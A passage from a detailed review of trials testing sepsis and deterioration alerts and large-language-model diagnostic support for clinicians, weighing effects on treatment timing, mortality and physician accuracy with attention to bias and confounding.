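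Among the 1,377 patients with a missing step, 29.6% of those in the paging weeks had all their orders placed on time, compared with 21.1% of those in the other weeks. Not all of these orders led to timely care. With pages, 22.7% of patients received the complete bundle on time, compared with 17.1% without, or one more patient for every 18 who triggered a page.

Mortality was 8.4% with pages and 8.3% without. This is weak evidence that the pages saved no lives, because the interval for the difference extends about 3 percentage points in either direction. If the complete bundle halved a patient's risk of death, giving it to another 5.6% of patients would lower mortality by only about 0.23 percentage points. Detecting that difference would take roughly 220,000 patients in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for the Copenhagen trial.

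*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews two trials of machine-learned alerts that also found faster treatment. The first, in the emergency department of a Thai hospital, randomized shifts to use either the model's alerts, shown on a display that all staff could see, or the usual rule-based alert. Of the 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour with the new alert and 60.1% with the old one. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter, at 46 minutes instead of 50. Taj and colleagues have some concerns about bias because the groups were unequal in size and staff knew which alert they were using.

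In the second trial, run in an American emergency department in 2019, the Epic Sepsis Model flagged patients to their doctors without interrupting them and messaged a pharmacist at the same time. For control patients, the system silenced the alerts but recorded when they would have appeared, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group.

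Taj and colleagues rate this trial's risk of bias as low, so the 42-minute gain is probably real. But doctors and pharmacists received their notifications together, so the trial can't show how much each group contributed.

### The SCREEN trial

SCREEN, the largest of these trials to report results, used one of the simplest alerts, a rule called qSOFA. On the wards of five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, the alert fired if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* explains that the alert appeared in the patient's record and on the charge nurse's handheld device. The nurse had to notify a physician, who then assessed the patient. The hospitals also trained their staff.

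All wards began with silent alerts, and groups of wards switched to visible ones in random order between 2019 and 2021. The analysis covered 60,055 admissions. The figures below come from Critical Care Reviews' appraisal of the trial. The ratios for deaths and for use of drugs to raise blood pressure are relative risks, and the others are odds ratios.

| Outcome | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
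|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| Emergency call for a collapsed patient ("code blue") | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
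| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |

#### How a benefit can appear after adjustment

The raw death rates were almost the same, yet the adjusted risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. This can happen in a stepped-wedge trial because most patients with alerts arrive late. If patients become sicker over time, the raw comparison is biased against the alerts. The next table is an invented example in which alerts reduce deaths by 15% in both periods.

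| Period | Deaths without alerts | Deaths with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 280 of 14,000 (2.0%) | 102 of 6,000 (1.7%) |
| Late | 180 of 6,000 (3.0%) | 357 of 14,000 (2.55%) |
| Both | 460 of 20,000 (2.3%) | 459 of 20,000 (2.3%) |

Something similar probably happened in SCREEN, which ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. Patients with visible alerts were more likely than the others to have COVID-19 on admission (11.8% vs. 5.2%) and to have weakened immune systems. Adjusting for the period was right, but it makes the estimated benefit depend on how well a statistical model captured the changes over those two years. Partly for this reason, Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as only moderate.

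#### Is the estimated benefit plausible?

The adjusted result amounts to one death prevented for every 206 admissions. Because the alert fired for only about 15% of patients, it would have to prevent one death for every 30 patients it flagged, or 3.3 per 100. Among flagged patients, 80.8% started new antibiotics during their stay when alerts were visible and 72.2% when they were silent, a difference of 8.6 per 100. If the whole benefit came from these additional antibiotic courses, nearly four in ten of them would have to prevent a death, which is hard to believe.

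Other care may have helped. Clinicians gave intravenous fluids within 12 hours to 14.4% of flagged patients whose alerts were visible and 6.8% of those whose alerts were silent, and some patients may have received the same antibiotics sooner. These comparisons are also unadjusted. A real but smaller benefit, near 7%, the smallest reduction in the interval, is easier to reconcile with what clinicians did.

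#### Possible harms

The adjusted odds ratios imply that for every 1,000 admissions, about five fewer patients died, about seven more started kidney treatment, one or two more caught *C. difficile*, and one or two more had a code blue call. *C. difficile* is a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on, so an increase would fit with greater antibiotic use, though the fall in resistant bacteria fits less well.

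The extra kidney treatment may reflect sicker patients rather than harm from the alerts, but the reduction in deaths relies on the same kind of adjustment. Anyone who accepts that reduction therefore can't easily dismiss the harms. Some patients may have needed kidney treatment only because they lived long enough to start it, but five fewer deaths can't account for all seven extra treatments.

### TREWS and the problem of quick responses

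The best-known claim that a machine-learned sepsis alert saves lives is about TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which monitored 590,736 patients in five American hospitals. When TREWS flagged a patient, it prompted the responsible clinician to evaluate the alert in the patient's record and confirm it if they thought sepsis was likely. Clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of the alerts, a high rate given how often they override other kinds, but they did not necessarily agree with the alerts they evaluated. In SCREEN, nurses and physicians each acknowledged the alerts for about 73% of flagged patients.

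The mortality analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

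#### Who gets a quick response?

The study did not randomize which patients had their alerts confirmed quickly. Taj and colleagues rate its risk of bias as serious because how promptly clinicians respond may depend on how clear the diagnosis is, how the illness is developing and how many staff are on duty. Each of these can also affect survival.

Suppose that 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 1,000 have confusing symptoms, which make their illness harder to treat. Within three hours, clinicians confirm 80% of the alerts for the obvious cases and 40% of those for the confusing ones. Suppose also that quick confirmation has no effect on survival.

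| Patients | Risk of death | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis | 12% | 96 deaths among 800 | 24 deaths among 200 |
| Confusing symptoms | 20% | 80 deaths among 400 | 120 deaths among 600 |
| All | 16% | 176 deaths among 1,200 (14.7%) | 144 deaths among 800 (18.0%) |

Mortality is 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly, the same difference as in the TREWS study, even though confirming the alert saved nobody. Statistical adjustment would remove the difference if the records showed which patients had confusing symptoms. Records contain blood pressure and laboratory results, but they are less likely to show how confusing a patient's symptoms seemed or whether the ward was short of a nurse at the time.

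But clinicians may also respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, which would make quick responses seem less beneficial than they are. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 3.3 points.

*Do Customized Electronic Health Records Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians*, a Society of Hospital Medicine conference poster, shows how misleading this type of comparison can be. Patients whose alert fired before a doctor ordered antibiotics received them a median of 0.9 hours later than those whose alert fired after the order. The second group consisted entirely of patients whom doctors had decided to treat without waiting for an alert, so it included many quick decisions, which makes early alerts appear to have delayed treatment.

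#### A fast response is not the effect of the alert

Even an unbiased estimate from the TREWS comparison would not measure what a hospital would gain by installing the system, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. The 3.3 points are the difference between a quick response and a slow or absent one, and clinicians would have recognised some of these patients quickly without any software. If TREWS raised the share of patients recognised within three hours from 50% to 60% (invented figures), and quick recognition cut mortality by 3.3 points, overall mortality would fall by only 0.33 points. Measuring the system's effect would require a control group with silent alerts, as in SCREEN.

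### Comparing mortality before and after an alert

COMPOSER, a machine-learning system used in two American emergency departments, sent nurses alerts with a prompt to notify a physician. Taj and colleagues report that mortality among 6,217 patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical forecast based on the period before the alerts (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5). Timely completion of the sepsis bundle rose by 5.0 percentage points.

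The increase in bundle use seems too small to explain the fall in mortality. A 1.9-point fall that equals 17% of expected mortality implies that about 11% of patients would otherwise have died. If the additional 5% of patients who received the full bundle had this average risk, and the bundle prevented all of their deaths, mortality would still fall by less than 0.6 points. The rest would have to come from faster or better care that the bundle measure missed, or from something else that changed at the hospitals. Antibiotics came sooner only when nurses indicated that they would notify a physician immediately. Nurses presumably did this for patients who looked ill, so this finding has the same problem as the ones about quick responses.

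Before-and-after studies can also overstate an alert's benefit, because the alert can lead staff to diagnose milder cases. This lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients a month and 20 die. After it introduces an alert, staff also diagnose 30 milder cases, all of whom would have survived anyway. Mortality falls from 20% to about 15%, a relative reduction of almost a quarter.

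That is about the size of the benefit in the meta-analysis of emergency department studies, which linked electronic alerts to a 22% lower risk of death. Only one of its 22 studies was a randomized trial. In England, NIHR's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative reduction in mortality among patients flagged by an alert in north-west London hospitals, but does not describe the evaluation as randomized. Some of these gains may be real, but this evidence is not strong enough for hospitals to expect the same results.

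### Does accuracy explain the differences?

The studies differ in almost everything except their aim.

| Study | Type of system | Recipient | Response tied to the alert | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American ward trial | Rule-based | Crisis nurse and, for medical patients, doctors | Joint bedside assessment | Silent alert, with two-thirds already on antibiotics | No gain |
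| Colorado children's trial | Machine-learned | Emergency clinicians | None reported | Existing sepsis pathways | No clear gain |
| Boston paging trial | Rule-based | Clinicians responsible for the patient | Complete the missing steps | Pop-up advisory without pages | More complete treatment, similar mortality |
| Thai trial | Machine-learned | All emergency staff, on a shared display | None reported | Rule-based alert | Somewhat faster antibiotics |
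| Pharmacist trial | Machine-learned | Doctor and pharmacist | Doctor and pharmacist act in parallel | Silent alert | Antibiotics 42 minutes sooner |
| SCREEN | Rule-based | Nurses and physicians | Nurse notifies physician, who assesses patient | Silent alert | Lower adjusted mortality, possible harms |
| TREWS | Machine-learned | Doctor or other responsible clinician | Evaluate the alert and confirm if sepsis is likely | Same alert without prompt confirmation | Lower adjusted mortality, serious risk of bias |
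| COMPOSER | Machine-learned | Nurse | Acknowledge alert and notify physician | Forecast from earlier period | Lower mortality, no concurrent control group |

Model accuracy does not explain this pattern. Both rule-based and machine-learned alerts changed treatment in some studies and not in others. The American ward alert had a PPV of 61% and no measurable effect, while COMPOSER, with a PPV of 20%, coincided with better care. The pharmacist trial produced the largest improvement in time to antibiotics, even though it must have used the much-criticised first version of Epic's model, since it took place three years before Epic released the second.

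Only the Thai trial compared a more accurate alert with a less accurate one. The model had an AUROC of 0.93, well above those of the rule-based scores, and more patients received antibiotics within an hour with the model than with the scores. This is some evidence that accuracy helps, but the new alert also had its own display in view of the whole team, which alone may have sped up treatment by four minutes.

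The required response doesn't fully explain which trials succeeded either. The American ward trial had dedicated nurses, a standard procedure and staff training, but still changed nothing. The main reason seems to be that so many patients were already receiving treatment. The Colorado alerts went to clinicians who already suspected sepsis. The Boston pages, by contrast, went to the responsible clinicians only when a patient was missing a specific step and there was still time to complete it. In the pharmacist trial, control patients waited a median of three hours for antibiotics, so there was plenty of room to speed up treatment. How much an alert can help depends on the care patients would have received without it, which is hard to infer from a model's AUROC or average PPV.

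Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* that such trials test a model together with its workflow, including who receives the output and what they do next. Taj and colleagues similarly conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on how hospitals route and act on alerts as on how well the model predicts. Both conclusions are reasonable, but they rest mostly on comparisons between trials that differed in many ways.

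Columbia University's SEPTIC trial can directly test whether it matters who receives the alert. It used a rule-based SIRS alert and randomly assigned each patient to one of four groups, in which the pop-up went to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. Every group used the same rule, so a more accurate alert can't explain any difference between them. The trial also excluded patients whose treatment was already under way, which should avoid the main problem of the American ward trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists 25,668 patients in the emergency department part, and BiotechHunter's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* lists another 12,284 on the wards. Both parts are complete, the ward part since July 2024, but Columbia has not published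 the results yet.

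## Do language models improve clinicians' decisions?

A cardiac arrest or sepsis alert covers one condition. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give advice on almost any problem a clinician describes. Its reply may include several possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests and treatments. This advice has no single alert threshold or PPV, because a reply can be partly right and a clinician can follow part of it. Researchers usually need experts to grade both the advice and the clinician's decision.

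Most chatbots give advice only on request, and they use only what the user types. If a doctor never asks a patient about chest pain, the chatbot won't have that information either. It can add medical knowledge, which should help most when the doctor lacks that knowledge.

### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known trial found almost no benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps.

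Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. When the researchers entered the cases themselves, GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it (95% interval −4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it (2 to 30).

The final diagnosis accounted for only two of the 19 points, so these scores are not rates of correct diagnosis. A model that writes out every relevant finding has an advantage on the other 17.

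All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4. Goh and colleagues suggest that they may have prompted it poorly, since a language model's answer depends heavily on how the user words the question. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds.

*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a trial with members of the public, published by Bean and colleagues in 2026. Participants read a medical scenario and decided whether and where to seek care, using either a language model or their usual sources. The model was accurate on its own, but much less so when participants supplied the information. They left out details or misread its first answer, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or gave different answers to similar symptoms. Doctors should have less trouble because they know how to summarise a case, but they can still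 leave out an important detail.

### Changing the order of work and the training

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) largely avoided the prompting problem by having 70 physicians paste each whole case into a customised GPT-4. They used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues' trial. One group received the model's analysis before answering, while the other answered first and then received the model's analysis and a comparison of it with their own answer.

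Physicians scored an average of 85% when they saw the AI's analysis before doing their own, 82% when they saw it afterward, and 75% when they had not yet seen it. The order made no clear difference to the total score, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16).

The 75% comes from the second group's first answers, so a second look at the case may explain part of that group's gain. A second look can't explain the 10-point advantage of physicians who had the AI from the start. The model alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section, or 90% according to its abstract. The model was not significantly better than the physicians with AI, but the researchers graded only 30 of its answers, too few to show that the physicians did as well as the model.

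There was also a new source of overlap in the transcripts. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it did not seem to do so reliably. A physician who treats the model's agreement as independent may therefore be counting their own opinion twice.

Another trial tested a later model, GPT-4o, with 58 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to recognise the AI's mistakes. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that physicians using the model scored an average of 71%, compared with 43% for those using conventional online resources. Because both groups had the same training, the trial measured the effect of GPT-4o on trained physicians, but not the effect of the training. The control group's low score left much more room for improvement than in the American trials, although the cases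 may have been harder.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which a model's errors misled physicians even though they had training in AI. Sánchez concludes that AI has improved clinicians' performance in well-defined detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about diagnosis looks too pessimistic in light of the later trials. It rests on Goh and colleagues' trial alone, because the review excluded preprints and did not try to be exhaustive.

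Results may also depend on the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five cases, with or without GPT-4. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. The review cautions that differences in scoring or in the available information could explain why GPT-4 helped here but not with diagnosis.

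### Do citations help doctors judge the advice?

A language model can cite sources for its answer, which might let a doctor check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians. They answered multiple-choice questions, saw a cited answer from a model called CORA, rated whether the citations supported that answer, and could then change their own.

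Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help, but the paper's counts imply that CORA alone was more accurate, at 87.5%. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | Accepted CORA's correction | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
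| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were much more likely to follow advice that seemed well supported, whether it was right or wrong. The study did not assign citations at random, so some physicians may have rated a citation as supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

Physicians' trust in supported answers was mostly justified. When they and CORA disagreed on these, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. A missing citation was a reason to trust CORA less, but CORA was still right twice as often as the physicians in those disagreements (50 times against 25). Physicians were sceptical of these unsupported answers and mostly rejected them, so they kept 23 correct answers but missed 33 corrections.

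### Harder cases

If language models mainly add knowledge, they should help most with unfamiliar problems. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* supports this. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented patients, then revised them after seeing an AI's recommendation. The share of plans that followed guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. It rose from 30% to 60% on specialist cases, but only from 61% to 74% on ordinary clinic cases. A language model graded the plans against published guidance. This grading may have favoured longer plans, while doctors in a busy clinic often write down only the most important steps.

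*RareLens*, a system for rare diseases, shows how shortfalls at each step can add up. Twenty-three physicians assessed 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without, and committed to an answer before seeing the system's advice. The table covers only the patients with rare diseases.

| Measure | Physicians alone | Physicians with RareLens | RareLens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a possible rare disease | 36.9% | 56.9% | 78.4% |
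| Also correct at first diagnosis | 7.0% | 32.4% | 52.3% |
| Correct at every stage, through treatment and prognosis | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

At screening, assistance corrected 49.8% of the physicians' errors but made 7.3% of their correct answers wrong. Assisted physicians flagged 73% as many patients with rare diseases as the system did alone. By the last stage, they had fewer than half as many complete successes as the system, but they still did about twelve times better than unassisted physicians.

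A low correction rate can reflect wrong advice from the model as well as doctors' rejection of good advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors, but the model's first-choice diagnosis was wrong in 43% of the 82 difficult hormone-related cases. The five junior specialists ended with the right answer in roughly 79% to 91% of the cases the model got right, so most of their remaining errors were in cases it got wrong.

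These five specialists made their own diagnosis first. Another six doctors saw the model's output from the start and were about as accurate, but they agreed with it less. They more often reached the right diagnosis when the model missed it, but also more often missed diagnoses it got right. Because the six were different doctors, some of them residents, the difference may not be due to when they saw the output.

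### The Kenyan trial

Studies of written cases can't show whether patients do better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial that measured this in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine.

The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o inside the clinics' record software. It analysed an officer's notes during the visit and displayed its advice with a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones. The advice appeared automatically, and officers could ignore it.

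The trial randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Staff who did not know which group a patient was in phoned the patient 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
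|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic decision for fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Diabetes test for patients identified as at risk | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) | 0.84 (0.56–1.26) |

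None of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest benefit was in the notes. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds were 74% higher that they found the recorded diagnosis appropriate, 71% higher that they found the treatment plan appropriate, and 68% higher that they found the notes comprehensive.

Better notes may reflect better thinking, but officers could also copy the AI's suggestions into the record. The antibiotic and diabetes results show no matching improvement in care, although the antibiotic comparison was small. Officers in both groups tested only about one in 20 of the patients they had identified as at risk of diabetes. Identifying more at-risk patients would have achieved little without more testing.

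#### Why the crude and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment allows each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate. This matters because the trial randomized officers, not patients, and the patients in the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group. Another saw 2% of the AI group and 13% of the control group.

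This can hide a benefit in the same way as the uneven periods in the SCREEN sepsis trial. If more of the AI group's patients attend clinics where failures are common, the raw totals can show no benefit even if AI lowers the failure rate in every clinic. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 estimates are not independent. The adjusted result is the better guide to the effect of AI Consult, and it is consistent with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

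#### What officers did with red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert. It judged 49.4% of them definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, and only 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Yet officers fully followed the advice in just 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's decision about the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

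These figures suggest that officers failed to use much of the good advice. Even if all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully were unjustified, at least 521 of the other 805 must have been unjustified too. In the panel's view, then, officers had no good reason for between about 65% and 89% of their decisions to depart from the advice.

Poor advice therefore can't be the main reason clinicians didn't always follow the suggestions here, though false alerts may have been the main reason in Copenhagen. But advice can be "safe and appropriate" without being necessary. For example, it can be appropriate to suggest another test even if the patient would have recovered without it.

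Officers may also have had reasons that the panel could not see. A patient may have refused a test or been unable to pay for it, or the clinic may have run out of a drug. An officer may have given the recommended advice aloud without writing it down. Some alerts may have appeared before the officer had finished entering the information. The trial did not measure how often any of this happened, so the 71.6% may overstate how many decisions were bad.

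#### Was non-compliance the reason for the result?

Even perfect compliance might not have produced a clear result, because treatment failure was rare. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would have required AI Consult to prevent half of failures. Many failures were probably not preventable, since symptoms can persist after good treatment. Penda's officers also had regular audits and feedback, which may have left less for the AI to improve.

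Suppose good advice could prevent half of the failures, and officers followed the crucial part of it in half of those cases. The failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, an odds ratio of about 0.75, which is almost exactly the trial's estimate. But the result would be the same if advice could prevent only a quarter of the failures and officers always followed the crucial part. The failure rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

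A larger trial could at least show whether the estimated benefit is real. It would need about 20,000 patients in each group, based on the sample-size formula used for the Copenhagen trial and the Kenyan researchers' adjustment for patients seen by the same officer. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

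The benefit would be worthwhile if it is real, because the adjusted estimate is about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and the model cost four cents per patient. Antibiotic spending was also about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, although the researchers chose that analysis after the trial.

### Evidence from emergency departments

Clinicians have time to read advice in primary care, but may not in an emergency. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies from emergency departments. Of the 20 with evidence about real-world evaluation, eight tested a system live or prospectively, and seven relied only on past records. None of the 23 used a generative language model, but the search ended in February 2025, so it would have missed later trials.

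The prospective evidence therefore comes from other kinds of AI, and it is a reason not to rely on results from past records. When one system moved into live use, its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on one measure and from 0.89 to 0.80 on another. Only three of the 20 studies that gave technical details described a plan for updating or maintaining the model.

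## Which ways of organising the response make alerts more useful?

Hospitals can decide in advance who will respond to an alert and how, so that the response depends less on whether a busy clinician chooses to act. Most of the evidence comes from systems that predict deterioration, which here means death, cardiac arrest or a need for intensive care in a patient on an ordinary ward. Many hospitals have a rapid response team for such patients, usually nurses and doctors with intensive-care skills who come to the bedside when called.

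### Three designs for deteriorating patients

#### Nurses who review alerts remotely

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, sends its deterioration alerts to remote nurses instead of ward staff. When a patient's estimated risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours reaches 8%, a remote nurse reviews the record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assesses the patient and calls the patient's doctor, who decides on treatment. The remote nurse then checks that staff follow the procedure.

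Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold while the programme was running with 28,462 in which a patient reached it before the hospital started the programme. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second died. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% interval 10% to 22%), although the model detected only 49% of deteriorations.

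The study did not randomize patients, and logistics determined the order in which most hospitals joined. The comparison group also included patients from the year before any of the 19 hospitals had the programme, so other improvements over time could account for some of the difference. The researchers found no clinically significant change in treatments or in how often staff measured vital signs, so they could not explain how the programme saved lives or rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture.

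Among patients who never triggered an alert, mortality hardly changed, which is evidence against a general improvement in care. But their intensive-care admissions fell by 6%, so something other than the response to alerts probably changed too.

The programme also included staff training, standard procedures for palliative care, and rapid-response nurses who were on duty at all hours and had no patients of their own. These nurses could help patients even without a model. Escobar and colleagues note that 21 hospitals shared the cost of the remote nurses, which a single hospital might not be able to afford.

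Remote review reduces the number of false alerts that reach ward staff, but a reviewer can also dismiss a correct one. In a hypothetical example, 15 of 100 alerts are correct, and reviewers pass on 14 of those and 34 of the 85 false ones. Ward staff then receive 48 alerts with a PPV of 29% instead of 100 with a PPV of 15%, but they don't receive the alert for one patient who needed help.

#### A discussion between nurse and doctor

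Stanford Hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. At a score of 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and doctor and instructed them to briefly discuss the patient using a checklist of possible causes. They had to consider preventive steps but did not have to take any particular one.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with those who just reached it. These two groups should be nearly alike except for the alert, so this regression discontinuity design is less prone to bias than comparing hospitals or years. At the threshold, the alert lowered the share of patients who had a rapid response call, an intensive-care transfer or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points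 (0.8 to 20.1). The researchers found no such drop at 65 in the same units before the alerts began.

The estimate is imprecise, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included patients whose scores were more than nine points from the threshold. It also applies only to patients with scores near the threshold of 65, who are not the sickest. The alert made no clear difference to deaths, with an interval from 6.4 percentage points fewer to 5.6 percentage points more.

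The main outcome is also hard to interpret, because two of its three components are staff decisions. Fewer rapid response calls could mean that fewer patients deteriorated, or that nurses and doctors who had just discussed a patient felt less need to call for help.

#### Alerts sent straight to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the same Epic model but sees additional rapid response calls as the way to save patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the group texts its red alerts, for scores of 60 or more, to the rapid response team instead of bedside nurses. It chose this to reduce the nurses' workload and avoid delays.

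Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals. After the hospitals started using the AI tool, the share of these patients' stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for risk. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

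That adjusted result amounts to about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 stays, while activations rose by 12.2 per 100. If the whole benefit came from the additional activations, more than one in four of them would have had to prevent a death. Some patients who would have had a visit anyway may have had one sooner, which makes the result more plausible. But the hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the patient record, and the researchers attribute the benefit to the combination. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from one another or from those of anything else that happened in the same years.

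### Does a required response explain the results?

Randomized trials suggest that requiring a response is neither sufficient nor necessary to make alerts more useful. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) studied 571 flagged patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. Alerts for a random half of the patients went to a rapid-response nurse who had no other duties and had to respond within 20 minutes. The software hid the alerts for the other half.

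Nurses called the patient's doctor more often with live alerts (28.7% of cases) than without them (19.6%). But similar proportions of patients went to intensive care (17.8% with live alerts and 18.2% without) and died (7.3% and 7.7%). Patients in the alert group left hospital about a day earlier on average. An earlier trial at the same hospital, summarised in *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, sent alerts to the nurse manager and also found no difference in intensive care transfers or deaths.

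The Barnes-Jewish results do not contradict the Kaiser study, because the 2014 trial was too small to detect a plausible effect on deaths. Its interval for the odds of death runs from about half to 1.8 times the control group's odds. Detecting a 16% relative reduction from a death rate of 7.7% would take about 6,800 patients per group. The hospital had also run a rapid response team since 2009, and ward nurses had been calling it more every year, so control patients were already getting much of the help the alerts were meant to bring.

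#### CONCERN, a passive icon with lower mortality

The CONCERN trial found lower mortality without requiring anyone to act on the alert. CONCERN is a machine-learning model that estimates a patient's risk from nurses' behaviour. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that it uses signs that nurses are watching a patient more closely, such as how often and when they assess the patient. The model shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name.

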